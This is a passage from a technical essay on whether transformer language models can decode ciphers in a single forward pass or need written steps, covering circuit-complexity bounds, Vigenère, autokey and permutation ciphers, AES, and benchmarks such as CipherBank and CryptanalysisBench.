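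| Dataset (vocabulary enciphered) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (50%) | 58.3 → 63.1 | 69.0 → 73.5 | 67.7 → 72.7 | 70.5 → 74.2 |
| Amazon (60%) | 64.7 → 72.3 | 72.6 → 77.9 | 77.2 → 80.2 | 80.8 → 85.0 |
| HellaSwag (30%) | 29.7 → 31.9 | 52.8 → 62.3 | 25.9 → 26.1 | 37.1 → 36.6 |
| WinoGrande (10%) | 53.7 → 55.5 | 61.3 → 62.5 | 53.4 → 53.1 | 63.5 → 63.5 |

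The reversible cipher gave higher accuracy in 13 of the 16 cases. Every model gained between 3 and 8 points on both review datasets. On the other two datasets, the gains were mostly tiny, except for Qwen's 9.5 points on HellaSwag. The paper marks even OLMo's 0.2-point gain on HellaSwag as statistically significant, which is implausible for a test of about a thousand questions. The size and consistency of the gaps are therefore better evidence than the significance labels.

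This is the cleanest available test of single-pass reading. The models answer with one token, such as "positive", and write nothing before it. The key is random, so they cannot remember it from training as they can with rot13. The cipher swaps whole tokens, so they don't have to find the letters inside them. The irreversible version measures how well a model does using only the unchanged words.

In the reversible version, the model has to break a code with help from the unchanged words and the labels. It needs this help because 20 reviews contain far too little information to reveal the whole key. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and a key that rearranges 60% of them contains several hundred thousand bits. At best, a model can learn the few replacements that recur in the prompt. Fang and colleagues made this easier by choosing examples that shared enciphered tokens with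 the text the model had to label.

On the review datasets, the gap between the two ciphers grew with more examples. For Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon reviews, it rose from 4.7 points with 5 examples to 7.6 with 20 and 10.1 with 50. On SST-2 it grew less steadily, from 2.6 to 6.5. On HellaSwag and WinoGrande it did not grow, and with 50 examples it was about one point. On Amazon reviews, the gap was widest when the cipher changed 40% to 60% of the tokens in the vocabulary. Above 70%, too little unchanged text remained for the model to understand the task.

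The larger model did not consistently benefit more from the reversible cipher. Llama 3.1 70B was more accurate than the 8B model under both ciphers, but with 20 examples its gap between the ciphers was 4.3 points on Amazon reviews and 5.1 on SST-2, compared with 7.6 and 4.8 for the 8B model. The 70B model has 80 layers and the 8B model has 32, so the gaps are probably not small because the models have too few layers. The sixth model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions, had gaps of similar size.

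The test gives weaker evidence about whether the models read the text. Suppose the cipher always replaces "love" with "today". A model may notice that reviews containing "today" tend to be positive and label the next one accordingly, without ever connecting "today" with "love". The irreversible cipher destroys this clue as well as the meaning. The shortcut would explain why the gaps were largest on reviews, and grew most there with more examples, because a single word often reveals a review's label. It does not work on HellaSwag, where the label is only the number of an option, but a model can still match repeated tokens between the description and the endings without knowing what they mean. Showing each enciphered word equally often under both labels would remove the shortcut for reviews.

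Fang and colleagues looked for more direct evidence inside Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced 30 common words in Amazon reviews with 30 others and translated each layer's vectors into tokens, as Brauer and colleagues did in their study of filler. At the position just before each replaced word, they compared how highly the model ranked the original word and its replacement as the next token. The original usually ranked higher at first, but as the replacement recurred, it overtook the original, most clearly in the deeper layers. There was no such trend with the irreversible cipher.

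The model may have learned to expect the new word where the old one would fit, or it may have predicted the new word because it had already appeared many times in the prompt, as language models tend to do. The irreversible version does not rule out the second explanation, because it has no single replacement that repetition could make more likely. A stronger test would check whether the model expects "today" specifically where "love" belongs, and not wherever any replaced word belongs. The researchers call the trends promising but weak.

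### Asking a general model to break a cipher

The evidence on explicit codebreaking by general models is thinner. Shen and Smith gave GPT-5 a cryptogram of "Simplicity saves strength", with its reasoning mode on. In one conversation it answered "Understand your limits", in which the last two words are the wrong length. In another, with extended thinking, it gave up after nearly eight minutes. Shen and Smith's own network got all but two letters right. The message has only 23 letters, fewer than the unicity distance, although the spaces help. One puzzle this short is little evidence about what GPT-5 could do with longer texts.

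Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *RASHID*. To study how models learn unfamiliar languages from a prompt, they made new languages by applying substitution ciphers to existing ones. The French "Ceci est une phrase d'exemple" became "Qâqi âlz ùsâ nyfélâ h'âjâxnrâ". The ciphers exchanged vowels only with vowels and consonants only with consonants, which leaves far fewer possible keys. For a plain alphabet with 5 vowels and 21 consonants, the key would shrink from 88 bits to about 72.

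The method works only if the model treats the enciphered text as a new language instead of undoing the cipher. To check this, the researchers gave 150 enciphered texts in Hindi, French, Turkish, Telugu and Polish to GPT-5.1 and told it to guess the language, work out the type of cipher, decipher the text and translate it into English. The prompt also included English meanings for many of the enciphered words and three enciphered texts with English translations. This is codebreaking with extra clues rather than learning from pairs of original and enciphered text, because the model never saw the originals, though a glossary of proper names may have revealed a few of the letter substitutions.

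GPT-5.1 failed at almost every stage. It consistently guessed that the original language was English, except when it was Polish, which the model often identified correctly. Its deciphered texts scored below 5 out of 100 on a measure of overlap with the originals, even when it had the right language. Its English translations scored 36 on another measure, compared with 42 when it used the clues without trying to decipher anything and 61 when it translated the original texts. Without the word meanings and examples, its translations were unrelated to the text.

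A lack of information probably doesn't explain this. Many of the texts were whole paragraphs, much longer than is normally needed to determine a key. Not knowing the language makes the search harder, but Shen and Smith showed that a small network can still decipher most of the text. They trained a version of their solver on seven languages and gave it 256 characters from a seventeenth-century book of enciphered Latin, without specifying the language. In a single pass, it got an average of 2.8% of characters wrong across 100 different keys.

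The main difference is probably training. The solver was trained on many thousands of enciphered texts with their solutions, while a general model's training rarely requires codebreaking. Bafna and colleagues accept that a language model might succeed with suitable training, more text and a better set-up. They ran GPT-5.1 at its default settings, so their result doesn't show what it could do with a long chain of thought. The leading models of late 2026 are also considerably stronger.

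## Repeating-key, rotor and chained ciphers

A simple substitution cipher uses one table for the whole message. Many other ciphers change the table after every letter, so the same ciphertext letter can stand for h in one place and s in another. These ciphers produce similar-looking output but differ in how a decoder finds the table for, say, the 500th letter. In some, the letter's position is enough to find it, while in others the table depends on all 499 letters before it. If depth determines what a model can read, a model that has the key should read the position-based ciphers in a single pass but need to write out intermediate steps for at least some of the others.

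### Vigenère and rotor machines

The Vigenère cipher shifts each letter of a message by an amount set by a keyword, which repeats until the message ends. With the key "pen", the first letter moves forward 15 places, the second 4 and the third 13, because those are the positions of p, e and n in the alphabet when a is 0. "The cat sat" becomes "ilr reg heg". The t in "the" becomes i and the t in "cat" becomes g, because they fall under different key letters.

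If the key has m letters, numbered from k_0, then letter i of the message is

p_i = (c_i − k_(i mod m)) mod 26

In a Vigenère cipher, each plaintext letter depends on one ciphertext letter and one key letter. A table of 26 × 26 = 676 entries covers every combination, and a circuit can look up all the letters at once. Vigenère is therefore in AC0, like rot13.

A transformer also has to work out i mod m, the letter's place in the key. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proved that seven layers are enough if every letter is its own token. The first layer marks the positions that are multiples of m. The second finds the nearest marked position at or before each letter, which gives i divided by m, rounded down. Later layers count the earlier positions with the same quotient, and that count is the remainder. If tokens contain several letters, or if the key skips spaces,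 the model first has to count letters, as it does with base64. The decoder is then in TC0 but no longer in AC0. With a chain of thought, the model can avoid counting by writing the keyword out under the message.

A rotor machine, such as the German Enigma, changes its table in a more complicated way. Each of its wheels contains wires that connect 26 contacts on one side to 26 on the other in a scrambled order, so a wheel at rest is a substitution table. In a machine with three wheels, the current for each letter passes through all three, turns round at a fixed reflector and comes back through them, which makes seven substitutions in a row. After each letter the first wheel turns by one place. When it completes a full turn, the second wheel moves by one place, and so on, like the digits of a car's mileage counter. After i letters, the three wheels have moved by

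i mod 26, ⌊i / 26⌋ mod 26 and ⌊i / 676⌋ mod 26

places from where they started. Enigma's real wheels moved slightly less regularly, but their positions still did not depend on the message.

A decoder that knows the wiring and the starting positions can therefore set the wheels for the 500th letter without decoding the first 499. It then needs seven lookups in a row, however long the message is, so decoding with the key takes constant depth. Enigma was hard to break because its key was secret.

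### Autokey ciphers

An autokey cipher starts with a short key and then uses the message itself as the rest of the key. If the key is the single letter d, the h of "hello" moves forward by d, the e by h, the first l by e, and so on, which gives "klpwz". The decoder seems to have to work in order, because it cannot undo the shift of one letter until it knows the letter before:

p_i = (c_i − p_(i−1)) mod 26

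But the previous letter is itself a difference, and so is the one before that. Substituting each into the next leaves a formula that contains only the ciphertext and the key k:

p_i = (c_i − c_(i−1) + c_(i−2) − … ± k) mod 26

For the o in "hello", this gives 25 − 22 + 15 − 11 + 10 − 3 = 14, which is o. If the key has m letters, the sum uses only every m-th letter of the ciphertext.

A TC0 circuit can add all these numbers at once, so autokey is in TC0 even though its steps seem to form a chain. It is not in AC0, as a simple case shows. Suppose every ciphertext letter is either a or n, which are numbers 0 and 13. Adding 13 and subtracting 13 have the same effect in a 26-letter alphabet, so the last letter of the message depends only on whether the number of n's is odd or even. Decoding that letter means computing parity, which AC0 circuits cannot do. The circuit classes given for these ciphers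 follow from the definitions and are not a published result.

Autokey is much easier to transcribe than to read in a single pass. During transcription the previous plaintext letter is already in the text, so the model needs only one subtraction per letter. But mistakes spread to later letters. With a one-letter key, a letter that is three places too high makes the next one three places too low, and the error alternates like this to the end of the message.

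Some versions remove this difficulty by using the previous ciphertext letter as the key instead of the previous plaintext letter. Each plaintext letter is then the difference between two neighbouring ciphertext letters. The output looks just as scrambled, but the whole ciphertext is visible from the start, so decoding each letter takes a single lookup.

*Learning the Enigma with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) describes one network design that learned to decrypt Vigenère, autokey and Enigma from examples. The network was recurrent, so it read one letter at a time and carried a state from each letter to the next. Its depth therefore grew with the length of the message, so its success is no evidence about what a transformer can do in one pass.

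### A running permutation

Autokey unrolls into a sum because shifts can be added in any order. A cipher can prevent this by rearranging its table in ways whose order matters. For example, the table of a small made-up cipher is a row of five boxes that hold the letters a, e, n, s and t, one in each. The ciphertext consists of the numbers 1 to 5. To decode a number, the reader takes the letter from the box with that number and then rearranges the row. After an odd number, every letter moves one box to the left and the first letter goes to the end. After an even number, the first two letters swap places. If the row starts as "a e n s t", the ciphertext 5 1 4 1 4 decodes as follows.

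| Number | Row | Letter | Rearrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | a e n s t | t | Move left |
| 1 | e n s t a | e | Move left |
| 4 | n s t a e | a | Swap first two |
| 1 | s n t a e | s | Move left |
| 4 | n t a e s | e | Swap first two |

The message is "tease". Finding the current row requires knowing the order of the moves and swaps, not just how many there were. Starting from "a e n s t", a move followed by a swap gives "n e s t a", while a swap followed by a move gives "a n s t e".

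Such a rearrangement is called a permutation. Repeated moves and swaps can produce all 120 permutations of five letters, and the ciphertext can require them in any order. Decoding a long message therefore includes solving the word problem for permutations of five objects, which is to decide whether carrying out a given list of permutations in order returns every object to its starting position. David Barrington proved in 1986 that this problem is NC1-complete.

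His proof turns any circuit of logarithmic depth into a list of permutations. Suppose one list has the overall effect P if condition A is true and no effect otherwise, and another does the same with Q for condition B. A combined list applies the first, then the second, then undoes the first, then undoes the second. If either condition is false, everything cancels. If both are true, P and Q generally do not cancel, because their order matters, so the combined list computes "A AND B". With five objects, one can choose P and Q so that the result is a suitable permutation for the next gate, which lets the construction continue through every level of the circuit. Each level makes the list four times as long, so a circuit with ten levels becomes a list of about a million permutations. Because the depth is logarithmic, the length stays polynomial in the size of the input.

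The construction needs at least five objects, the smallest number for which the word problem is as hard as anything in NC1. With four or fewer, order still matters, but the problem breaks down into a few rounds of counting, which a TC0 circuit can do.

So unless TC0 equals NC1, no transformer can decode this cipher at every length in a single pass. But a model can decode it easily if it writes down the row after each number. Transcription helps less, because each decoded letter shows the contents of only one of the five boxes.

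### Scores on Vigenère

In theory, Vigenère is among the easiest of these ciphers, but language models have done very badly on it in tests. *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) enciphered 262 invented texts, such as customer records and police reports, with each of nine methods, giving 2,358 problems. The models could reason step by step, and an answer counted only if every character was right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the methods. The last column shows the results when the prompt also described the rule.

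| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1, rule described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot13 | 83.2 | 59.9 | 73.3 | 88.4 |
| Reversed alphabet | 75.2 | 79.0 | 58.8 | 86.5 |
| Swapped neighbouring characters | 6.9 | 32.1 | 0.4 | 75.0 |
| Vigenère | 1.9 | 7.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Of the 16 models with published scores, 15 got less than 2% on Vigenère. OpenAI's o1 is listed at 7.25%, but that figure is probably a mistake. Elsewhere the paper gives o1 0.87% on short texts and 0.68% on long ones, and its breakdown of o1's errors is consistent with 260 wrong answers out of 262, a score of 0.8%.

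These scores do not test the prediction, because the prompt never included the key. It gave three pairs of plain and enciphered texts, and the model had to work out the rule and the key from them. DeepSeek-R1 almost always failed even to undo the character swap, which requires no key and hardly any computation, until the prompt described the rule. It then succeeded three times out of four. Describing the rule did not help with Vigenère, because the key was still missing.

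The published Vigenère examples in *CipherBank* fit the key "acl", which means shifts of 0, 2 and 11, but the key advances at every character, including spaces, digits and punctuation. In the usual textbook version, the key does not advance at spaces. In one example, "Date of Birth" became "Dcee zf Miteh". The letters of "Date" are shifted by 0, 2, 11 and 0, the space uses up the next 2, and the "o" is shifted by 11. A model that followed the textbook version would go wrong after the first space even with the right key, and the description in the prompt did not mention the difference.

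Most models made almost no progress even by a more lenient measure, which scores an answer between 0 and 1 by how few single-character changes would correct it. Because a shift of 0 leaves a third of the letters unchanged, and the cipher does not alter spaces, digits or punctuation, much of the ciphertext already matches the plaintext. Copying the ciphertext of one published example would score about 0.6. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.71 on Vigenère, and every other model averaged less than 0.57.

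All these models date from early 2025 or before. On KOR-Bench, where the prompts state the rule and the key, o1-preview already solved most of the cipher problems. The low Vigenère scores are therefore better evidence that models of that period were bad at finding keys than that they couldn't use them.

Korrapati and colleagues ran a cleaner single-pass test, with the same 12-layer design and pairs of encoded and plain letters as in their work on substitution ciphers. When every key in training had 32 letters, the network reached 100% accuracy after 32 pairs, as soon as it had seen every shift in the key once. On English text, it did better than simple lookup programs even before that, because it could guess likely letters.

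But the network had learned something narrower than Vigenère. With 16-letter keys it should have needed 16 pairs, but it still needed 32. With 20-letter keys, its accuracy stayed near chance however many pairs it saw. It probably always copied the shift from 32 letters earlier, which works only if the key length divides 32, as 16 does and 20 does not.

The researchers then trained a transformer on keys of every length from 4 to 32. Its accuracy levelled off at about 70%, even with 1,535 pairs, while a program that tried each length reached 100% after 32 pairs. A circuit could try all 29 lengths at once and keep the ones that fit, so the task needs little depth. The transformer still failed to learn the cipher fully, even though it trained on nothing else and tokenization wasn't an obstacle. The researchers suggest that a larger network or longer training might do better.

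### How far a few dozen layers can go

The permutation cipher tests the opposite case, because in theory a single pass should fail on long messages. Li and colleagues, who proved in 2024 what written steps add, also trained small transformers to combine a list of permutations of five numbers. They compared three kinds of training. In the first, the network learned to give only the final answer. In the second, it learned to write out the combined permutation after each item in the list. In the third, it learned to predict these intermediate results as it read the list but could not read its predictions back.

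The third kind of training matters because the intermediate results are themselves useful information. If they helped only by teaching the network more about the task, it should have benefited even when it could not reuse them, but only the networks that wrote the results down solved the task well. The others mostly got about 20% right, the same as random guessing among five numbers.

For comparison, the researchers ran the same test on adding numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by 7. This is the same kind of problem as autokey, with 7 in place of 26 and no alternating signs. Shallow networks did well on it at moderate lengths when training gave them the running totals, even if they could not write the totals down. Writing them down helped most on long lists. The circuit classes predict this contrast between the two tasks.

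Despite the failure on permutations, some models could combine them without written steps. Permutations must be combined in order, but they can be grouped in any way. A network can combine neighbouring permutations in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, covering 1,024 permutations in ten rounds.

Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how many layers this takes. For every regular language, which includes the word problem for five objects, they constructed a transformer that handles inputs of up to n symbols with

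4 ⌈log2 n⌉ + 5

layers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For 1,000 symbols that is 4 × 10 + 5 = 45 layers, slightly fewer than Gemma 3 12B has. A model with 32 layers has room for 64 symbols (the paper gives 107, because it leaves out the rounding), and one with 80 layers has room for about 262,000. Doubling the length of the message costs only four more layers.

Even if the five-letter cipher is outside TC0, a large model in principle has enough layers to decode, in one pass, most messages people would actually send. This is the main objection to the second half of the simple prediction.

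The construction assumes slightly idealised attention and does not show what training achieves, so Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million lists of permutations. They used only 60 of the 120 permutations of five objects, which are enough to keep the problem NC1-complete. For each depth, they recorded the longest list on which the best network still got at least 95% right. The results fit the line

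layers = 4.8 × log2 n − 15.8

closely, with an r² of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect fit. According to this line, 6 layers manage about 23 permutations and 24 layers about 310. If the line continues beyond the depths they tested, 1,000 permutations would take about 32 layers, which is fewer than the construction needs.

Making the network wider was a poor substitute for adding layers. With 6 layers, doubling the length of the network's vectors let it handle only about seven more permutations. At that rate, it would need vectors of about 2^145 numbers to handle 1,000.

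These networks were trained with the correct intermediate result at every position. The third group in the experiment by Li and colleagues was trained in much the same way but failed. Two differences could explain this. Each permutation was a single token here, while the earlier networks had to assemble each one from seven tokens, and the earlier study concentrated on shallow networks. Both differences also suggest that the task would be harder for a general language model than the line implies. Ordinary text rarely comes with labelled intermediate results, and a message is not split into one token per permutation.

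A cipher for the whole alphabet would be harder still. The networks had to track one of only 60 permutations, far fewer than the possible tables of 26 letters. The number of layers would again grow with log n, because the model can look up all 26 letters in parallel and so combine two tables in a fixed number of layers. But each position would have to store a whole table, and the model would need more layers to interpret the decoded text.

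### Parity and what training can find

Parity is the clearest evidence that training may not find a decoder that a transformer can express. One layer is enough to compute parity, and it was enough in experiments by Li and colleagues, but the small transformers that Altabaa and colleagues trained did not learn it.

The problem becomes far harder when only some of the bits count and the learner doesn't know which. Kim and Suzuki (2024) studied this version in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*. The input is a string of d bits, and the answer is the parity of a hidden set of k of them. If 20 of 40 bits count, there are about 138 billion possible sets.

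Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Here that direction contains almost no information. The answers for any two different sets agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a nearly correct guess scores no better than a completely wrong one. Kim and Suzuki proved that when k grows in proportion to d, training on final answers alone cannot do noticeably better than chance within a polynomial number of updates. The proof allows tiny worst-case errors in the gradients and assumes that the learner does not compare examples with one another. A standard method for solving systems of equations does compare them and finds the hidden set easily.

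Writing out the intermediate steps removes the difficulty. If the answer depends on eight bits, the solution gives the parity of four pairs, combines these into two results, and combines those into the answer, for a total of seven steps. Each step uses only two earlier values, and finding the right two is easy because the training data shows each step's result. Kim and Suzuki proved that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn the whole procedure in a single update if training supplies the correct earlier steps. If the model has to rely on its own earlier steps, it needs extra data for checking them and a number of updates that grows with log k, where k is the number of bits that determine the answer.

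An autokey decoder is easier to learn than a hidden parity because the letters in its sum follow a regular pattern. But the result explains how a model could fail at a decoder well within TC0 and then succeed with written steps. In that case, the steps would help by making the decoder learnable, so the improvement would not show that the model had too few layers.

Once a model has learned to decode with written steps, further training may let it do without them. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, proved this for hidden parities. Their transformer has log2 k layers for a parity of k bits, so three for eight bits. In the first stage of training, the model sees and predicts all seven steps. In the second, blanks replace the four pair results, and the model has to predict the remaining three steps without them. In the third, blanks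 also replace the next two results, and the model predicts only the answer. At each stage, another layer takes over one level of the calculation. An earlier method removed the steps one at a time, which would take seven stages here instead of three.

After training, the model gives the answer in a single pass, with ten layers replacing 1,023 written steps for 1,024 hidden bits. The number of training examples it needs is still polynomial. Training on the final answers alone would have failed, even though the same architecture could always represent the solution.

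The proof covers a simplified transformer whose attention pattern is fixed in advance to match the levels of the calculation, and whose weights are rounded to whole numbers after each stage. The blanks stay in the input, where they provide space for intermediate results, as filler tokens do. Nobody has proved the same for permutation ciphers, although combining permutations in pairs has the same branching structure. If the result extends to them, a model that now needs written steps for such a cipher could learn to read it in a single pass without extra layers.

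## Modern encryption and models that can run code

A cipher's strength depends on how much work an outsider must do to decode it without the key, and we can learn very little about that from the depth of the decoder. The permutation cipher in the previous section needs a deep decoder but offers almost no protection, because its key is the starting order of five letters and an outsider would have to try only 120 orders. A shallow circuit can decode modern encryption with the key, but nobody has found a practical way to decode the best ciphers without it.

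### The fixed size of AES

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is the most widely used cipher in which both sides share one secret key. AES-128, the version with a 128-bit key, encrypts text in blocks of 128 bits, or 16 letters, and puts each block through ten rounds.

To decode a block, a computer first derives eleven round keys from the key and then undoes the ten rounds in reverse order. In each round it rearranges the 16 bytes, replaces every byte using the S-box (a table of 256 entries, read backwards for decoding), and combines the block with a round key using XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ. In nine of the rounds it also mixes the bytes in groups of four.

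In AES-128, a block and its key together always have 256 bits, so one fixed circuit can decode any block, and a longer message only needs more copies of that circuit in parallel. If each block is encrypted independently, decoding AES is therefore in AC0, like decoding rot13. The same is true of any cipher with a fixed block size, however strong it is.

Counting steps is more informative. A circuit of two-input gates can look up a byte in about 12 steps. The whole decoder takes roughly 300 steps, including the round keys, according to an estimate based on the public design of AES. The upper bound for Gemma 3 27B was more than 11,000 steps, so depth does not rule out decoding AES in a single pass with the key. But GPT-4 did not even learn a table for rot2, so training is very unlikely to produce an AES decoder by accident.

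Cryptographers often study AES with fewer rounds, and these weakened versions show how little its strength depends on depth. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) lists the best known attacks on them. The table adds the number of steps needed to try every key against the full cipher, and converts steps to time at a billion steps per second.

| Rounds | Steps without the key | Time |
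|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 2^16 | less than a thousandth of a second |
| 6 | about 2^40 | 18 minutes |
| 7 | about 2^99 | 20 trillion years |
| 10 (full AES-128) | 2^128 | about 10^22 years |

Each extra round adds only about 30 steps to the decoder's depth, but going from five rounds to six multiplies the work needed for the attack by 17 million, and going from six to seven multiplies it by more than 10^17.

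### Strong cryptography in shallow circuits

Two theoretical results show that the low circuit classes very probably contain strong cryptography. AES can't settle this question because its key and block sizes are fixed, and the question is about schemes whose keys and inputs can grow.

The first concerns one-way functions, which are easy to compute but which no efficient algorithm can reverse on typical outputs. Multiplying two large primes is a likely example, since nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes on an ordinary computer. Benny Applebaum, Yuval Ishai and Eyal Kushilevitz proved in 2004 that if NC1 contains a one-way function, there is also one in which each output bit depends on at most four input bits. Such a function has constant locality, so a constant-depth circuit can compute it even with two-input gates.

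Their proof replaces a function with a masked version that reveals the same result and nothing more. Parity is a simple case. To mask four bits x_1 to x_4, one chooses three random bits r_1 to r_3 and outputs

x_1 ⊕ r_1,  r_1 ⊕ x_2 ⊕ r_2,  r_2 ⊕ x_3 ⊕ r_3,  r_3 ⊕ x_4

where ⊕ stands for XOR. If the bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and the random bits are 0, 1, 1, the output is 1, 1, 1, 0. Each random bit appears twice, so when a reader combines all the outputs, the random bits cancel and leave the parity of the original bits, which is 1. The outputs give away nothing else about the four bits. No output depends on more than three bits, although parity itself depends on all of them.

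A similar trick works for every function in NC1. One way is to take Barrington's lists of permutations and insert a random permutation after each item and that permutation's inverse before the next. The masked function is as hard to reverse as the original, because anyone could use an output of the original to generate a matching masked output. A method for reversing the masked function would therefore reverse the original too.

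A one-way function is not yet a cipher, because nothing guarantees a key that makes the way back easy. In 1997 Moni Naor and Omer Reingold supplied what a cipher needs, a pseudorandom function in TC0. This is a function with a secret key whose outputs no efficient algorithm can tell from random ones without the key. Their key is a list of secret numbers a_0 to a_n. For an input with binary digits x_1 to x_n, the output is

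g^(a_0 · a_1^(x_1) · … · a_n^(x_n)) mod p

where p is a large public prime and g is a public number. For the input 101, the exponent is a_0 × a_1 × a_3. The main work is multiplying long lists of numbers, which TC0 circuits can do in constant depth.

To encrypt a message, the sender splits it into numbered chunks, applies the function to each number, turns the results into random-looking bits and XORs these with the chunks. The receiver does the same with the encrypted chunks, and the second XOR cancels the first, so decoding with the key is in TC0. Someone without the key would have to solve a problem about powers of g. Nobody knows an efficient way to do this on ordinary computers, though a large quantum computer could solve it.

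The simple prediction from the first section applies only to a model that has the key. If the function is as secure as cryptographers believe, a model without the key could not read the cipher even if it wrote out polynomially many steps.

### Shallow decoders that are hard to learn

A model might still learn to decode a cipher from examples, as a network did with Vigenère. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved in 1989 that learning some shallow decoders from examples is as hard as breaking well-known ciphers such as RSA.

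RSA encrypts messages with a public key and decrypts them with a private key. Anyone with the public key can make as many training examples as they like by encrypting random messages. An efficient method that could learn to decrypt from those examples would break RSA. Kearns and Valiant showed that learning to predict one bit of the message slightly better than chance would also break it.

The decoder in their proof is shallow. Decoding an encrypted number c means raising it to a secret power d and taking the remainder after dividing by a public number N. If each example also lists c, c², c⁴, c⁸ and so on, the decoder only has to multiply the right powers together and take the remainder. For d = 13 these are c, c⁴ and c⁸, since 1 + 4 + 8 = 13. A TC0 circuit can do this, but finding the right powers amounts to finding the private key.

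Kim and Suzuki's result on hidden parities was about gradient descent, and another algorithm solves that problem easily. Kearns and Valiant's result applies to every efficient learning method, as long as RSA is secure. Their result also holds for finite automata, so a model may be unable to learn a decoder from examples even when it could easily run it by writing one step per symbol.

AC0 circuits are less able to hide secrets. Nathan Linial, Yishay Mansour and Noam Nisan showed, also in 1989, that an algorithm can learn any AC0 function from random examples in only slightly more than polynomial time. Majority gates, which let a circuit count, therefore also let it compute functions that are much harder to learn.

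These results mean that no amount of training on encrypted messages and their solutions should teach a language model to decode a strong cipher with a hidden key. They do not apply when the prompt supplies the key. The design of AES is public, so a model can learn the procedure from its description and apply it with any key it receives.

### AES by hand

Suppose that a model has the key and wants to decode one AES-128 block in a chain of thought. Deriving the round keys takes 40 S-box lookups, and the ten rounds take 16 each, which makes 200. At 99% or 99.9% accuracy per lookup, the formula q^n puts the chance of getting all 200 right at

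0.99^200 ≈ 13%  or  0.999^200 ≈ 82%

The lookups are only a small part of the work, as a count of all the operations on single bytes shows.

| Step | Operations per block |
|---|---|
| S-box lookups | 200 |
| XORs to derive the round keys | 170 |
| XORs with the round keys | 176 |
| Multiplications and XORs to mix the bytes | 1,008 |
| Total | 1,554 |

If the model performs each operation with 99.9% accuracy, its chance of decoding the block falls to about 21%. At 99.8%, the per-letter accuracy o3-mini reached on shift ciphers, the chance would be about 4%. If each operation takes ten tokens to write down, the model also needs about 15,000 tokens to decode 16 letters.

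Favoring likely words helped GPT-4 recover from mistakes in rot13, but it would hardly help with AES. The intermediate values in AES look random, so the model can't tell when one of them is wrong. A wrong lookup in the last round of decoding spoils one letter, one in the round before spoils four, and any earlier one spoils all 16, so a mistake will usually turn the whole block into nonsense.

### Serial in one direction only

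Encrypting every block separately has a weakness: identical blocks of text give identical blocks of ciphertext. One classic remedy is cipher block chaining, or CBC, which XORs each block of the message with the previous block of ciphertext before encrypting it. If p_i is block i of the message and c_i is block i of the ciphertext, then

c_i = E(p_i ⊕ c_(i−1))

where E is AES encryption with the key and c_0 is a random block that the sender transmits with the message. The sender cannot start on a block before finishing the one before it. A message of 1,600 letters has 100 blocks, so encrypting it takes 1,000 rounds in a row.

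The receiver already has the whole ciphertext and can compute

p_i = D(c_i) ⊕ c_(i−1)

for every block at the same time, where D is AES decryption. Decoding takes ten rounds and one more XOR, however long the message is. The autokey cipher that used the previous ciphertext letter as its key had the same property. A mistake in decrypting one block also leaves the others intact, whereas a mistake during encryption changes everything that follows.

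Nobody knows a practical way to compute CBC encryption without processing the blocks in order. Because the block size is fixed, CBC encryption with a given key is a finite automaton, and a transformer can in theory simulate any finite automaton with a number of layers that grows as log n, where n is the input length. But this automaton has 2^128 states, and the general construction is unusable here because it has to track what happens to each of them.

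A model that had somehow learned AES could in principle read a long CBC message in one pass, but it would still need written steps to encrypt a long reply in CBC. Time-lock puzzles, by contrast, require a chain of sequential steps to decode.

### Decoding with code

A model that can run code does not have to do these computations itself. If it has the key, it can decrypt an AES message with a few lines of code that call a standard library. The processor does the 200 lookups and every other step exactly. Depth no longer matters either, because a short loop can run for billions of steps, while a chain of thought needs at least one token for each step it records.

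The model still has to choose the right cipher and mode and pass the key and ciphertext to the program without errors. If the message is in a file, the program can open it directly. If it is in the prompt, the model may have to copy it token by token. A message of 300 letters in CBC mode becomes 428 characters of base64. At 99.9% accuracy per character, the model would copy all of them correctly only 65% of the time, and one wrong character would garble at least one block. In many newer modes, decryption fails entirely if the message has been altered.

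Running code also lets a model carry out methods that it knows but can't apply reliably on its own. Musawi and Lu saw this problem in GPT-4o, which wrote correct programs for shift ciphers but gave wrong answers alongside them. A model with the key and a working interpreter can easily decode all the encodings and ciphers in the earlier sections, whatever their circuit class.

Without the key, the model has to break the cipher. The cipher's strength and the available computing time then limit its ability to do so, and rearranging the decoder's steps doesn't remove those limits.

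### From ciphertext alone to a working attack

An early test of language models on modern encryption gave them no key and let them write at most 1,536 tokens. Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Mismatched-Generalization*, encrypted 501 texts with each of nine methods, from a shift of 3 to AES, and tested six models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Even with solved examples in the prompt, none of the models decoded any AES text exactly.

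That score doesn't measure the models' depth or skill, because decoding those texts would have meant breaking AES. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the models' answers for AES scored between 0.19 and 0.22, which must be roughly what a wrong guess in English scores by chance. Their similar scores on several older ciphers are therefore not evidence that they partly understood the text.

The zero on AES also means something different from the near-zero scores on RSA, because AES is unbroken and the test used a weak form of RSA. Maskey and colleagues used a public number of 3,233, which is 53 × 61, while real RSA uses numbers with more than 600 digits. Their sample ciphertexts also show that they encrypted each character separately, so a given letter always became the same number. This turned RSA into a substitution cipher, and the longer texts probably contained enough letters to solve it.

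*CryptanalysisBench*, from July 2026, has 191 tasks, most of them based on designs submitted to public competitions for new cryptographic standards. The model gets a scheme's source code and a Linux environment where it can run programs, and it has two hours to write an attack that works automatically. A separate program holds the secret keys and reruns the attack with new ones, so the model gets no credit for an explanation without a working attack.

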